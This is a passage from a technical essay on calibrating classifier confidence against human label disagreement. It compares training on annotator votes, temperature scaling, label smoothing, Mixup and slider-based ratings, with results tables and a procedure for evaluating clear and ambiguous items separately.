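Averaging the votes within each class gives every cat photograph the same soft label, so the further drop from about 0.36 to 0.28 came from knowing which photographs people disagreed about. Sampled votes worked as well as full distributions, for the same reason that one vote per item is enough to fit a temperature.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on clear items. The researchers collected about six new annotations per image for part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for a set of artificial digits that blend two numerals. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The table gives test-image results for the most capable of the three small networks in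 the study, split by whether the annotators agreed.

| Test images | Accuracy, trained on majority labels → votes | KL divergence, trained on majority labels → votes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | 93.5% → 95.2% | 0.175 → 0.181 |
| MNIST, disputed | 73.7% → 76.6% | 1.661 → 0.669 |
| Artificial digits, unanimous | 92.5% → 96.5% | 0.266 → 0.262 |
| Artificial digits, disputed | 60.7% → 65.1% | 0.905 → 0.479 |

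Training on people's votes brought predictions on disputed images much closer to people's answers and barely changed the divergence on unanimous images. A single temperature above 1 increases the divergence on any unanimous image the model classifies correctly, because it lowers the model's confidence in the answer everyone gave.

However, the divergence on unanimous images may have stayed steady because two opposite changes offset each other. When everyone agrees, KL divergence is $-\ln$ of the probability of the agreed class, so fewer mistakes should have lowered it. On the artificial digits, accuracy rose by four points but the divergence hardly moved, which suggests that the network also became less confident in its correct answers. Pavlovic and colleagues report such a drop late in training. The average probability of the majority label fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on unanimous images and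 from 0.73 to 0.61 on disputed ones, so clear items lost some certainty, but only a quarter as much as disputed ones.

The confidence also ranked images better. On MNIST, its rank correlation with the share of annotators who marked "unsure" strengthened from −0.47 to −0.70. The tasks and networks were deliberately simple, so larger classifiers may behave differently. Six matching answers are also weak evidence that an image is clear.

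Training on votes helps less on harder tasks. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on top of fixed pretrained networks, using either majority labels or votes. The data were ChaosNLI, a politeness dataset and 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs chosen to include many contested ones. Training on votes left accuracy about the same on two datasets and raised it from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI. The abstract says KL divergence fell by 32% on average, but the reductions calculated from the paper's results are 32% for the photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, an average of 20%. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, so even a network trained on votes often missed which sentence pairs divided people.

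Singh and colleagues didn't apply temperature scaling to the networks trained on majority labels, so some of the gain may come from correcting general overconfidence. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (Koller, Kauermann and Zhu, 2022) does include temperature-scaled majority-label networks in its comparison, which uses satellite images that ten experts had sorted into types of urban area.

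| Training labels | Loss against votes, unscaled | Loss against votes, with temperature scaling | ECE, unscaled | ECE, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.38 | 1.17 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Votes | 1.21 | 1.07 | 5.8% | 5.9% |

Temperature scaling alone brought predictions about as close to the experts' votes as training on the votes alone did, and combining the two brought them closest. The two methods therefore fix partly different problems. Koller and colleagues measured ECE against majority labels, so a network that correctly predicts divided votes can look underconfident on that measure. They also don't separate images by how much the experts agreed.

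### Softening every label by the same amount

Label smoothing needs no votes. It mixes each training label with an equal distribution over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.91 and each other class 0.01. These values are the same for a clear photograph of a ship and a blurred one of an animal. A network that reproduced them exactly would put 9% of its probability on the wrong classes for every clear photograph. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that leaving out smoothing worked best for ordinary sentence pairs on which the network was already confident.

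Label smoothing can still improve average results. In the satellite experiment, it lowered the loss against votes from 1.38 to 1.23 for the network trained on majority labels. But Pavlovic and colleagues cite research in which smoothing made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues also use smoothed labels to fit a temperature when no votes are available. They set the smoothing amount $\varepsilon$ to the average probability that the uncalibrated network gives to classes other than the majority label. For ResNet-50, this gave a $T$ of 3.08 and an ECE of 1.57%, close to the 3.18 and 1.51% from real votes. A fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 did much worse, with an ECE of 7.44% in a separate comparison on the same photographs, where ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 3.90%.

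The estimate measures the network's uncertainty and errors, which may not match how much people disagree. For one network that classified skin conditions, the estimate gave a temperature of 3.98, while simulated votes gave 2.68. Even the right temperature lowers confidence on clear items. At $T = 3.08$, confidence on the clear photograph from the earlier ten-class example is about 0.85.

### Mixup

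Mixup trains a network on blends of two items. It averages their inputs with a random weight $\lambda$ and averages their labels with the same weight:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Blends of items from different classes often fall where the classes overlap, so the network learns to divide its probability there.

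Chidambaram and Ge proved that a version of Mixup that blends only nearby items avoids the failure of temperature scaling in their example with overlapping intervals. In that example, one class covers the positions from 0 to 1 and another covers 0.5 to 1.5. With this version of Mixup, the average KL divergence stays below a fixed limit instead of growing with the number of classes.

We can also calculate Mixup's effect on clear items if we assume that it blends only items from these two classes, that every weight $\lambda$ is equally likely, and that the network learns the average target at each position. The table compares the network's predictions with those at the best single temperature for ten classes.

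| Position | True probabilities of the two classes | Best single temperature | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (clear) | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.03 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| 0.3 (clear) | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.03 | 0.92 and 0.08 |
| 0.7 (ambiguous) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.03 | 0.52 and 0.48 |

Mixup gives nearly the right uncertainty on the ambiguous item and does much better than temperature scaling on the clear ones. It still adds some uncertainty to clear items, especially near where the two classes overlap, because blends of them also fall there.

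Photographs don't lie on a line in this way. A photo of a cat laid over a photo of a dog doesn't look like a blurred animal that could be either. Pavlovic and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that people don't label blended images in proportion to the mixing weights. This may be why Mixup barely improved the match with human votes in Peterson and colleagues' experiments.

Chidambaram and Ge report much larger gains over temperature scaling, but they are hard to interpret. On their two overlapping clouds of points, Mixup had an NLL of 0.19 with little overlap, then 0.75 and 0.82 as the overlap grew. Predicting 50% for every point would give an NLL of 0.69, which is better than Mixup's result in the two cases with more overlap. The poorly fitted temperatures noted earlier also exaggerate Mixup's advantage.

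Mixup had an ECE of 0.116 when the two clouds were mostly separate, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling. Blending five points at a time raised Mixup's ECE to 0.198, possibly because more blending made the network less certain about clear points. Chidambaram and Ge found that blending more than three real photographs at a time made networks underconfident.

Their photograph experiments can't show whether Mixup separates clear items from ambiguous ones, because the label noise was unrelated to how hard an image was to classify. To create overlap, they paired the classes at random and changed a fixed share of each class's training labels to its partner. A sharp photograph of a cat was therefore as likely to get the wrong label as a blurred one. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, NLL was 1.31 for Mixup and 3.21 for temperature scaling.

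### Asking people for a number instead of many votes

Another way to save on votes is to ask a few people how likely a statement is. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (2024), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme used two or three such ratings per sentence pair, which annotators gave by moving a slider. To compare a three-class prediction with a rating, they converted it into one score:

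$$s = 1 \times p_{\text{entailment}} + 0.2 \times p_{\text{neutral}} + 0 \times p_{\text{contradiction}}$$

Adding the ratings as a second task when training RoBERTa on SNLI labels brought its predictions closer to the votes in ChaosNLI. The average error per class fell from 18.3 to 17.4 percentage points for the smaller of two models and from 16.1 to 15.0 for the larger one, and accuracy rose slightly. The training pairs were the same with and without the ratings, so the ratings themselves must have helped.

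When each item gets a single rating, a clear item and an ambiguous one can have the same score. A pair that everyone calls neutral scores 0.2, and so does a pair that 10% of people call entailment, 50% neutral and 40% contradiction. Pavlovic and colleagues avoided numerical ratings for a different reason, citing evidence that people are poorly calibrated when they estimate probabilities. Their "unsure" option requires a simpler judgment and records doubt about each class separately.

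### Checking clear and ambiguous items separately

Most of these experiments report only averages over all items. An engineer can find out what a method does to clear items with a small test set that has repeated labels:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs the system will handle, and keep it out of training and calibration.
2. Have several people label each item independently, and use their votes to divide the sample into clear, ambiguous and in-between items.
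3. Collect a few new votes on each item from other people, because some items look clear only by chance.
4. For each part, calculate the network's accuracy, average confidence and average entropy, before and after calibration. Also calculate the share of new votes that match its predictions.
5. Calculate the excess spread in each part with the earlier formula for $S(G)$: the share of probability outside the top class minus the share of votes against the prediction.

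The next table shows invented numbers for a three-class task with 300 clear and 100 ambiguous items. "Votes" is the average share of people who chose the predicted class.

| Items | Version of the classifier | Accuracy | Votes | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Excess spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No calibration | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Clear | One $T$, majority labels | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
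| Clear | One $T$, votes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.34 | +0.06 |
| Clear | Retrained on votes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| Ambiguous | No calibration | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.24 | −0.38 |
| Ambiguous | One $T$, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| Ambiguous | One $T$, votes | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.15 |
| Ambiguous | Retrained on votes | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.04 |

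With the temperature fitted to votes, average confidence is six points too low on clear items and 15 points too high on ambiguous ones. These errors nearly cancel over all 400 items, where average confidence is 0.85 and an average of 0.86 of the votes match the predictions. With 300 clear items, chance could shift the measured error rate by about two points either way, so the six-point gap is probably real, but the one-point gap after retraining may not be.

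Because votes defined the clear group, the engineer should repeat the calculation on a group that can be identified without them, such as the items with the widest logit gaps. If the excess remains there, a per-item method could use the signal that identified the group to reduce it.

The right choice also depends on what the probabilities are for. If a system files items automatically and the majority label counts as correct, confidence should match accuracy on clear items and on ambiguous items separately. In the invented example, the temperature fitted to majority labels does this well for clear items but leaves confidence eight points too high on ambiguous ones. If the system has to predict how people will divide between labels, the retrained network is the best of the four methods.

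A system that sends ambiguous items to a reviewer needs a different comparison. The engineer should set the thresholds so that every version sends the same number of items, then count how many of those are ambiguous. With two classes, every temperature will give the same count, so any improvement has to come from a method that changes how the classifier ranks items by uncertainty.
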